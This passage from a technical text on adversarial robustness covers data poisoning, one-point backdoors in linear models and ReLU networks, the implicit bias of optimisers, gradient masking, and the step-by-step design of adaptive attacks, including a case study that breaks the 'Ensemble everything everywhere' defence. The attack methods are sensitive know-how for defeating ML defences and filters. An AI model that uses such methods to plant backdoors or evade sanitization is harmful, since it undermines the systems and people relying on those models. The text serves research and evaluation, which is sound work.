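An intercept changes which points reduce the margin most. With one, the boundary could shift left, and the point at (0, 0.1) would reduce the margin only to about 1. But a positive point at (−1.8, 0), only 0.2 from the negative point, would reduce it to 0.1. *Truth Serum* (2022) uses this geometry to violate privacy. The attacker adds a point with the opposite label close to a target example, then infers from the resulting model's margin whether the target was in the training set.

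A simpler attack is to add a mislabelled copy of an existing point. This makes the data non-separable, which a tester would notice at once, whereas the point at (0, 0.1) passes the separability check.

### What remains true after poisoning

The certificate for the deployed weights still holds, because the radius formula uses only the weights and the input. For the poisoned model, it correctly gives a radius of about 0.1 at (2, 0). Corollary 1 also holds, since gradient descent converges to the most robust classifier for the three points it received. The margin ratio still approaches 1, because the solver computes the best margin from the same poisoned data, so the only warning sign is the small size of the margin itself.

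The attack refutes a different claim, that standard training with the right optimiser will produce a robust model from whatever data the developer collects.

A tester can look for influential points by removing the points with positive coefficients one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal. In the example, removing (0, 0.1) raises the best margin from 0.1 to 2. But an attacker can defeat this check by adding the point twice, since removing one copy then changes nothing.

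### Attacks on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that adding one malicious training point can substantially raise a soft-margin SVM's error rate. They took an image from one class, gave it the label of the other class, and changed its pixels step by step to increase the model's loss on validation images. The attacker knew the training data. In example runs with 100 training images of two digits and C = 1, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

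Larger training sets are not always so fragile. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the best available attacks, limited to 3% added data, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The error rate of a linear SVM rose by less than 4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, a pair that Biggio and colleagues had also used, but by more than 30 points on Enron, a spam-detection dataset. In their theory for linear models, which explains much of the difference, poisoning does less harm when the classes are far apart and vary little, and when the attacker can add points only within a small range.

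Filtering out unusual training points is a common defence, but attackers can anticipate it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) raised a linear SVM's error rate on Enron from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, despite such filters. The attack evades some filters by placing many poisoned points in a few locations, so that they don't look isolated.

All these figures concern errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can also tamper with training data to reduce robustness. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) studies classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and certify a radius from the result. Imperceptible changes to the training images of one class reduced the average certified radius of that whole class.

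In the two-point example, the added point creates a backdoor, which leaves ordinary predictions alone but lets the attacker change the answer by making a prepared change to the input, called a trigger. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one point is enough even with a fixed penalty. If clean data never use some direction, a point in that direction with a length above 1/√C always creates the backdoor without changing any predictions on clean data. If every direction is in use, a longer point in a random direction works with high probability, and the attacker does not need to know any individual training example.

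In experiments, Peinemann and colleagues added one point to training sets of 1,000 to about 50,000 examples. The resulting classifiers gave the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. However, the trigger can be very large. On CIFAR-10, it was about four times as long as the longest clean input, so it would be far outside any ordinary perturbation set. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether filters would detect the added point.

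Some attackers can change only the training labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the fewest label changes that could make a linear classifier give a chosen answer at one input is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The paper instead computes upper bounds on this number for 15 datasets, with averages between 1% and 31% of the training labels. In one case, changing the labels of two of about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough for a linear classifier to classify a 0 as a 4. But these bounds show only that a suitable classifier exists. On that digit dataset, models retrained on the changed labels gave the chosen answer for only 17% of the targeted inputs.

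### Defences with guarantees

Some training methods provably tolerate poisoned data. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, weights the training points to limit the harm corrupted points can do to the gradient, then minimises the weighted hinge loss. If the clean data have a large margin and a suitable distribution, the method tolerates a constant share of corrupted points, however small the target error rate.

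Another approach divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Changing one label then affects at most one vote. Suppose eight of ten classifiers vote for the winning class, two vote for another, and ties go to the winner. An attacker has to change four votes, so the prediction is safe against three changed labels. This assumes that changing one label is enough to change a vote. If every classifier can withstand four changed labels, each vote takes five, so the attacker needs to change 20 labels and the prediction is safe against 19.

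In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues calculate this larger number efficiently. They find how many label changes each classifier withstands by using the fact that very wide neural networks behave like SVMs or regression models with a particular similarity measure. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) had already derived such exact certificates, but its method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes withstood across the test set was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts and the new calculation than with 1,000 parts and the older count.

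These voting certificates guarantee that the prediction at a clean input stays the same when labels change, but not that the robust radius around that input does. The point at (0, 0.1), for example, changed neither of the original predictions but reduced both radii by a factor of 20.

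## Whether the guarantee extends to nonlinear networks

Corollary 1 remains true for linear models despite rounding errors and poisoned data. Its proof does not work for nonlinear networks because it relies on a property that only linear scores have.

### The step that fails

A perturbation δ changes a linear score by w·δ for every input, so a single number, ‖w‖∗, measures the worst effect. In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues try to repeat the derivation for a general score f. They cannot split f(x + δ) into f(x) and a term that depends on δ alone, so the perturbation stays in the problem.

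They get further by assuming that f is exactly linear within some distance ξ of every training point. The gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇f(x), then takes the place of w. A prediction withstands all perturbations of size ε, for any ε below ξ, exactly when

y·f(x) > ε‖∇f(x)‖∗

In a linear model, the input gradient ∇f(x) is the weight vector, so an optimiser that favours small weights also favours a small input gradient. In a network with several layers, the input gradient depends on all the layers and can differ from one input to the next, so small weights no longer guarantee the largest distance to the decision boundary.

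The formula also needs its limit ξ. Suppose a network with one input feature computes f(x) = 1 − 100·max(0, x − 0.1), and the training point x = 0 has label +1. The gradient there is zero, so the formula without its limit would give an infinite radius, even though the score reaches zero at x = 0.11. The formula holds only up to ξ = 0.1, where the function bends. Faghri and colleagues link this failure to gradient masking.

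### Margins in the space of weights

There is still a theory of implicit bias for nonlinear networks. Most of it concerns homogeneous networks, where scaling all parameters by α scales the output by α^L. A standard example is the two-layer ReLU network, which computes

f(x) = the sum over neurons j of vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The ReLU is the function max(0, z). Each neuron has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. L is 2.

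Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the central theorem, which combines results by Lyu and Li with results by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss. Once the total loss is low enough to ensure that every training point is correctly classified, the parameters θ converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem:

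minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point

At a KKT point, θ is a sum of the gradients of the scores yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) with respect to the parameters, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient that is zero unless the score is exactly 1. Under mild assumptions, every minimum meets these conditions, but a point can meet them without being even a local minimum. For linear predictors, every KKT point is a global optimum, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) points out, but for nonlinear networks the optimiser may miss the largest margin even in the space of weights.

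Tsilivis and colleagues proved in 2025 that steepest descent in any norm approaches KKT points of the same problem with that norm in place of ℓ2, according to Gronich and Vardi's *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). Gronich and Vardi extend this result to optimisers with momentum. Signum, and Adam without its stability constant, approach KKT points for the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector.

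These results have conditions that ordinary training often violates. The main theorems require the output to be a smooth function of the parameters, which rules out plain ReLU but allows ReLU raised to a power above one. They also assume that training steps are infinitesimal and that the parameters converge in direction to a solution with a positive margin. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. For L = 2, a rate of 1/t qualifies and a constant rate does not. The same threshold bounds the slow regime of Adam in deep linear networks.

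Even if all these conditions hold, they don't guarantee a robust radius. These optimisers tend to find solutions with a large value of the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖), which depends on the network's output only at the training points. In a linear model, those outputs and the size of the weights determine how far each training point is from the boundary, but two solutions for a nonlinear network can have the same outputs at every training point and very different boundaries between those points.

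Explicit penalties have the same gap. Faghri and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues extended the theorem behind Corollary 3 to ReLU networks, but the margin is again measured in weight space. On CIFAR-10, Faghri and colleagues tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. Unlike in linear models, robustness fell as the penalty shrank. They suspect that a larger network and longer training might reverse this, but they did not test it.

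### Two networks with the same scores

Vardi and colleagues give an example in which the network with smaller weights is much less robust. There are d features and d training points. Point i has the value √d in feature i and zero elsewhere, and half of the points have each label. Both networks have one neuron per training point, with an output weight equal to that point's label:

- In the network with thresholds, neuron j computes max(0, 2xⱼ/√d − 1), where xⱼ is feature j.
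- In the network without thresholds, neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ/√d).

Every training point has a score yᵢf(xᵢ) of exactly 1 in both networks. The table compares their sizes and ℓ2 tolerances. For each network, the sum of squared parameters is the smallest that can be reached by shifting scale between the two layers, which does not change the output.

| Network | Features | Sum of squared parameters | ℓ2 perturbation tolerated |
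|---|---|---|---|
| With thresholds | 100 | 204 | 5 |
| Without thresholds | 100 | 20 | 1.4 |
| With thresholds | 10,000 | 20,004 | 50 |
| Without thresholds | 10,000 | 200 | 1.4 |

A neuron with a threshold outputs zero until its feature has risen by √d/2, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. Without thresholds, an attacker can raise all the features of the opposite class slightly, and their effects add up. Thresholds increase the parameter norm and contribute nothing to the scores at the training points, so a method that favours small parameters may drop them.

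This comparison doesn't show where gradient flow ends up, because the network without thresholds may not be a KKT point. Vardi and colleagues address this by proving a theorem about every KKT point.

### Training that ends at fragile networks

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues concerns two-layer ReLU networks of any width. All m training inputs have length √d, each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, and the inputs are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the theorem requires

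m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

At every KKT point, adding a single vector to the training points of one class and subtracting it from those of the other then changes the prediction at every training point. The vector points along the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, and its ℓ2 norm is at most a constant times √(d/m). By contrast, a network with one neuron per training point can tolerate perturbations of size proportional to √d.

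If the inner products stay bounded and m grows in proportion to d, a perturbation whose size does not grow with d is enough. With about √d/log d random inputs, the perturbation's size grows roughly as d^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10 for d = 10,000, compared with 100 for √d.

The theorem limits m so severely that for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, it would allow at most 1,024 training images even if they were all exactly orthogonal. The actual training set has 50,000 images, and they are far from orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for larger datasets that restricts only the points with the smallest score, but nobody can tell before training how many such points there will be.

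Their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 features, using up to d^1.5 training points, and gradually raised the learning rate until the loss fell below 10^(−30). A single perturbation far smaller than √d still changed the predictions at all points whose scores were within 10% of the smallest. These made up at least 92% of the points in the runs with the larger training sets. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

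Robustness on training points is easier to achieve than robustness on new inputs, so this is a strong negative result where it applies. But too little training data could still explain it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) rules out that explanation by allowing training sets much larger than d, the number of features. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all points in a cluster share a label. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² points, which is about 580 for nine clusters and 3,072 features.

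Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly. Yet for almost all new inputs, a perturbation of size at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the prediction. An attacker can construct this perturbation from the cluster centres alone, without access to the trained network. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand perturbations of size √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

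A linear classifier helps to explain the size √(d/k). With k = 100 orthogonal cluster centres in d = 10,000 dimensions and no noise, the most robust linear classifier without an intercept weights every cluster equally and tolerates perturbations of size √(d/k) = 10. Gradient descent on a linear model finds this classifier, as Corollary 1 guarantees. A ReLU network with one thresholded neuron per cluster tolerates 50, but gradient flow on such networks ends at solutions whose tolerance grows no faster than the linear classifier's. The trained network can therefore be as robust as a linear model, but it lacks the extra robustness that a nonlinear network makes possible.

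The theorem of Frei and colleagues also requires very favourable data. As printed, its condition requires more than 50 million features for ten exactly orthogonal clusters if the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, where d is the number of features, the condition allows nine clusters in 3,072 features. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, so networks may be fragile on other data too, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

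Both theorems describe limits of gradient flow. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses gradient descent over a finite time, for two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights and fixed output weights. It proves that each neuron's weights approach an average of cluster centres when the clusters are exactly orthogonal. A perturbation against that average therefore affects many clusters at once, as in the linear classifier.

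They also found a remedy that needs no attacked inputs. If the training labels identify the individual clusters instead of only the two classes, gradient descent provably learns the clusters separately. Combining the cluster scores into two classes then gives a classifier with optimal robustness, up to constant factors. Experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the benefit of finer labels, but the method requires someone to supply those labels.

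### A network that standard training makes robust

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the network instead of the labels. They replace the ReLU response of each neuron by

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

and call this a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. With p = 1, it is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ordinary response multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that points at the average of five orthogonal clusters has a cosine of 0.447 with each centre. With p = 3, its response to each centre is only 20% of the ordinary response, whereas a neuron that points directly at one centre keeps its full response there. Training therefore tends to turn neurons towards single clusters.

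The data have K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, and the noise must be small relative to the number of features. Min and Vidal compare two classifiers on these data. The first uses ordinary ReLU neurons that point at the average of each class, and its critical ℓ2 radius is 1/√K. The second has one pReLU neuron per cluster, with p of at least 2, and its critical radius is √2/2 (about 0.707). This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could tolerate larger perturbations at both centres.

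With 100 clusters, 50 in each class, an attacker can start at a positive centre, lower all 50 positive components by 0.01 and raise all 50 negative ones by 0.01. This perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.1. In the first classifier, the positive and negative responses both become 0.5, so the score falls to zero. In the second, with p = 3, cubing shrinks the small responses, so the 50 negative ones total only 0.00005, while the positive response is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97.

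In 2024, Min and Vidal proved these radii for the two constructed classifiers but only conjectured that training finds those classifiers. Their evidence included a proof about the early phase of training on a simplified dataset and experiments with ten clusters and 1,000 features. Li, Pan and colleagues then proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that on Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds an optimally robust classifier without adversarial examples. Standard training can therefore provably produce a robust nonlinear network if the architecture suits the data.

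The assumptions about the data are hard to meet outside such examples. The clusters must have orthogonal centres, equal sizes, and noise that is the same in every direction and every cluster, and the guarantee covers only ℓ2 attacks. Min and Vidal relaxed these conditions in their 2024 experiments on real data. They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, after subtracting the mean image and scaling every image to length 1. Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain the gain. Classifiers trained on features from a pretrained image network also became more robust as p increased.

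These measurements used gradient-based attacks, which can miss adversarial examples in a pReLU network. Take the second classifier with p = 3, an input exactly at a positive cluster centre and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The gradient there points only along that centre, because every other neuron's response has zero slope. An attack that follows the gradient shrinks the component along the centre from 1 to 0.2, where the score is still positive at 0.008, so the prediction stays the same. Moving 0.8 towards a negative centre would change the prediction, but the attack never finds that direction. Noise in real inputs and random starting points make such a complete failure less likely, but a tester should still try attacks that move towards inputs of the other class.

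### Slow convergence again

Gradient descent may also approach a robust boundary too slowly to reach it in practice. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study one of the simplest possible cases, a ReLU network with two neurons and the training points −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, where it tolerates any perturbation smaller than 1. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost every starting point that classifies both inputs correctly, the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

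Each neuron has one weight and one bias, and the boundary eventually lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting values, while the denominator grows like ln t. If all biases start at zero and the weights have the right signs, the boundary is at 0 before training begins. Unless the weights are exactly balanced, training first moves the boundary away from 0 and then brings it back very slowly.

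Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a common random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a low loss. In theory, more than 10% of successful runs have a numerator of at least 1. Such a run needs a denominator of at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position. At the growth rate above, reaching that denominator takes on the order of 10^43 steps, even before dividing by the step size.

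Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that the 2025 guarantee by Min and Vidal also describes continuous training and doesn't account for how long it takes. Their own lower bound does not cover pReLU networks, so it doesn't show that those are equally slow. Dividing each step by the loss, the remedy from the linear case, is not certain to work. They warn that in a ReLU network, such large steps can overshoot and leave neurons permanently inactive. Nobody has shown in general that these faster methods keep the same bias in nonlinear networks.

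### What an evaluator may carry over

Claims about nonlinear networks are stated in the same way as claims about linear models. Evidence that the optimiser approached a KKT point is relevant to how the network was trained, but it cannot support a value of ε.

A nonlinear network can exceed the best linear margin, so its robustness needs a different benchmark. A simple one is half the distance, in the attacker's norm, between the two closest training points with opposite labels. No classifier can withstand larger perturbations at both points. In the example with 100 features, this limit is 7.07. The network with thresholds reaches 71% of it, and the network without thresholds reaches 20%. A particular architecture may be unable to reach the limit, so a low percentage does not by itself prove that a better network exists.

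The radius formula still works where a ReLU network is linear. For a two-layer network, the distance from an input to the bend of neuron j is |wⱼ·x + bⱼ|/‖wⱼ‖∗. If ξ is the smallest of these distances, the smaller of ξ and |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖∗ is a valid certificate. At the training points of the network with thresholds, this certificate is 5, the exact radius. In the network without thresholds, every training point lies exactly on the bends of the other neurons, so the certificate is 0 and guarantees no robustness, although the true radius is 1.4.

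The sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which bounded the best margin of a linear model, gives a first attack that takes little computation. Vardi and colleagues proved that it works against every KKT point in their setting, and a tester can compute it without access to the network. With 100 features, it changes the predictions of the network without thresholds at a size of about 2. It needs a size of 50 against the network with thresholds, although an attacker can bring that network's score to zero at a size of 5 by shrinking the input's one nonzero feature. A tester can therefore use the attack to refute a claim of robustness, but not to support one.

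Corollary 1 still applies in full to a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a fixed network, but it then covers perturbations of those outputs, not of the original input. Extending the guarantee to the input requires a proven bound on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. If that factor is at most 50, measured in the relevant norms, a radius of 2 in the outputs guarantees a radius of 0.04 at the input.

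## Designing adaptive attacks where no formula exists

For most nonlinear networks, no formula gives the worst perturbation, so a tester has to search for it. Suppose a developer trained a network with SGD, without adversarial examples, and claims 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255. The claim is false if perturbations of that size can make the network misclassify more than 40% of the test images. If the tester can get only 35% misclassified, the claim may be true, or the search may have been too weak. Most of the work in designing an adaptive attack is ruling out a weak search.

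### Three causes of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues traced the gradient masking in the defences they examined to three causes, and each has its own remedy.

Some defences contain an operation without a useful derivative. Take the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −4) and the input (2, 0.5), and suppose a defence rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to the input does not alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the input unchanged. The attacker can instead keep the rounding when computing the score, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. The gradient is then (3, −4) again, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.6 reaches (1.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.2. The substitution belongs only in the gradient calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the score, the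 attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Other defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects a single random draw. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true value of one partial derivative is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time.

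The remaining cause is very deep computation. If a defence first runs the input through a long optimisation loop, the gradient can vanish or explode during backpropagation. Attackers can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that it leaves unchanged. They write the input as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces such inputs, and search over z.

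The share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

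### Tests for masked gradients

A network from standard training can mask its gradients even if it contains no rounding, randomness or loops. For instance, its scores may be so large that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. A tester should therefore check the gradient before relying on it.

One check is to plot the loss around a few inputs. For each input, the tester plots the loss over a plane spanned by two directions, one towards a known adversarial perturbation and the other random and at right angles to it. If no adversarial perturbation is known at the claimed ε, the tester can use one found at a larger ε. Gradient steps work well if the plot shows a smooth slope, but they make no progress on a flat surface and get stuck at nearby local maxima on a spiky one.

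Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should not occur if the search is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not increase the success rate, although it allows every perturbation that a smaller ε allows.
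- Accuracy stays above zero however large ε becomes.

The pixel range determines some values for the last test. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model then gives every image the same answer, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. With ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model gives the same answer to every possible image.

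The last test can expose a fault in a gradient attack on the pReLU network with p = 3 from the previous section. If the attack starts exactly at a positive cluster centre, it stops at ε = 1, where the score reaches zero and the gradient vanishes, so it doesn't produce a negative score at any ε. But the score is negative at the nearest negative centre, which is only 1.41 away.

A model can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. A smooth rise in the loss during an attack is not good evidence of robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step attacks on small networks trained to recognise clothing. Loss curves and gradient directions looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better.

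### Building the search

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a plain gradient attack on the whole model and adding complications only when it fails, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose. If the model uses randomness, the tester can first fix the random draws to see whether the loss surface becomes smooth, but the final attack should average over draws because the deployed model will make new ones.

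If one component masks the gradient, the tester can replace it with a smoother one, attack the modified model, and try the resulting perturbations on the original. This transfer attack is a fair test because a perturbation counts only if it stays within the perturbation set and changes the original model's answer, regardless of how the tester found it.

The loss needs as much care as the gradient. It should not flatten when the model is confident, which is a reason to use differences between scores instead of the usual training loss. A higher loss should also mean a more successful attack. Suppose that the true class is A and that two perturbed images get these scores:

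| | A | B | C | Highest wrong score minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second image | 2 | 3 | 0 | +1 |

Only the second image fools the model. An attack that minimises only A's score would choose the first image, even with a perfect optimiser. The score difference in the last column ranks the two correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses. They also found that aiming for one wrong class at a time can be easier than aiming for any wrong answer.

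Gradient-free attacks provide an independent check. Some estimate a useful direction from the model's scores at many nearby points. Others need only the predicted class. These attacks start from an input that the model assigns to another class and move it towards the original while it stays misclassified. In the pReLU example, the straight line from the positive centre to a negative one crosses the boundary halfway, at a distance of 0.707, which is the network's true critical radius. The gradient attack could not find it.

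The tester should then increase the number of steps and random starting points until robust accuracy stops falling. If doubling the steps still lowers accuracy, the search has not converged. The tester should also run the attack at the claimed ε, then at larger values until accuracy reaches zero. The larger values are only for testing the attack.

Finally, an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, since an attacker needs only one success. The tester therefore has to combine the results input by input, as with union accuracy.

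Testing whether one optimiser produces more robust networks than another requires running this whole procedure separately on each network. For example, if one optimiser leads to larger scores, the gradient used by a loss-based attack might vanish only on that network, and the measured advantage would be a numerical error.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an image classifier called "Ensemble everything everywhere" and claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The defence had withstood AutoAttack. When an attack started from a blank image and aimed for the answer "cat", the result had cat-like features, as is often the case with robust classifiers. This suggested that the gradients were informative.

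The defence has three parts. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It then classifies the copies with a network that produces a set of class scores at several intermediate layers, not only at the end. A rule called CrossMax combines these sets in three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the layer's favourite class gets 0.
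2. For each class, subtract its highest remaining score across the layers.
3. Give each class its third-highest result across the layers, and choose the class with the highest value.

An invented example with two classes shows how this rule can obstruct a gradient attack:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | CrossMax | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
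| Dog | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1.8 |

The answer is "cat", and an attacker needs three of the five layers to favour "dog", which layer 5 already does. CrossMax gives "cat" a constant 0, and the −3 for "dog" depends only on layer 3, so the gradient contains no information about the other layers. Once layer 3 has moved far enough, the gradient switches abruptly to layer 2. With the mean of the scores, all five layers contribute to the gradient at every step.

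Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The model behind the 72% claim was not public.

Two tests revealed gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an input was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made the surface much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over draws also removed most of the large spikes.

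The other test, from Zimmermann and colleagues, replaces the network's final layer and retrains it so that every input is certain to have a nearby adversarial example. It then runs the attack from the defence's own evaluation on the modified model. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then built their own attack in stages. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs because the defence is random:

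| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, transferred from a model with the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more draws, more steps and a loss based on score differences | 11.3 | 13.8 |
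| Adapted Auto-PGD, separately designed | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Worst result for each image from the last two attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Even the plain attack in the third row did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the randomness. Transferring perturbations from the model without CrossMax brought the largest single improvement on both datasets. These perturbations also worked against the original model, so CrossMax had not made it robust. The strongest version of the attack averaged up to 100 gradients at each step, and in the Auto-PGD tests, averaging more than 100 didn't consistently help.

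The adapted Auto-PGD attack also started with a perturbation limit of 3ε, then reduced it to 2ε and finally to ε. A larger region makes it easier to find a promising direction, and only the final perturbation has to stay within ε.

With 100 images, the sampling error is about three percentage points, far less than the fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. The cat-like images had been misleading, because a model can have interpretable gradients, as many robust models do, without being robust.

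The attackers also made a serious mistake. In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total could reach several times the limit. Some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked images and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence. Any tester can run this kind of check, which protects developers from false refutations.

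### AutoAttack and the choice of attack software

AutoAttack automates the parts of this procedure that do not depend on the defence. It runs four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, the FAB attack, and a gradient-free random search. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the user has no settings to tune. AutoAttack makes results from different laboratories comparable and catches many weak defences.

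AutoAttack is a standard program that does not examine how a defence works, so it will not replace an aggregation step such as CrossMax with a mean or design a loss for an unusual output. On CIFAR-100, it left the "Ensemble everything everywhere" model with 47.9% accuracy, although other perturbations could reduce that to 13.6%. An AutoAttack result is therefore a good starting point for a nonlinear model, but the tester still has to look for causes of gradient masking specific to that model.

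The choice of implementation matters too. AttackBench, the benchmark that exposed a large gap between two libraries' versions of Auto-PGD, ranks attacks by how close they come to the best known result. According to its 2025 summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, each attack runs on the same models with the same limit on model and gradient evaluations, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε for that attack. AttackBench then builds a combined curve from the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each ε. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and the combined one, and a score of 1 means the two coincide.

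The ranking covers 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD, PDPGD, DDN and σ-zero were consistently among the best. DDN is designed for ℓ2 perturbations and σ-zero for ℓ0, so the methods are not interchangeable. Auto-PGD takes more computation than PDPGD, especially on large images.

The score compares each attack with the best result from any of the tested attacks, so a high score does not show that an attack is close to the true optimum. If masking defeats all of them, the best one still scores 1.

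### Canaries planted during training

Standard tests measure robustness on whatever inputs the test set happens to contain. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed creating difficult cases deliberately. A canary is a training image with a false label. The audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on the original data, and find each training image's most likely wrong class.
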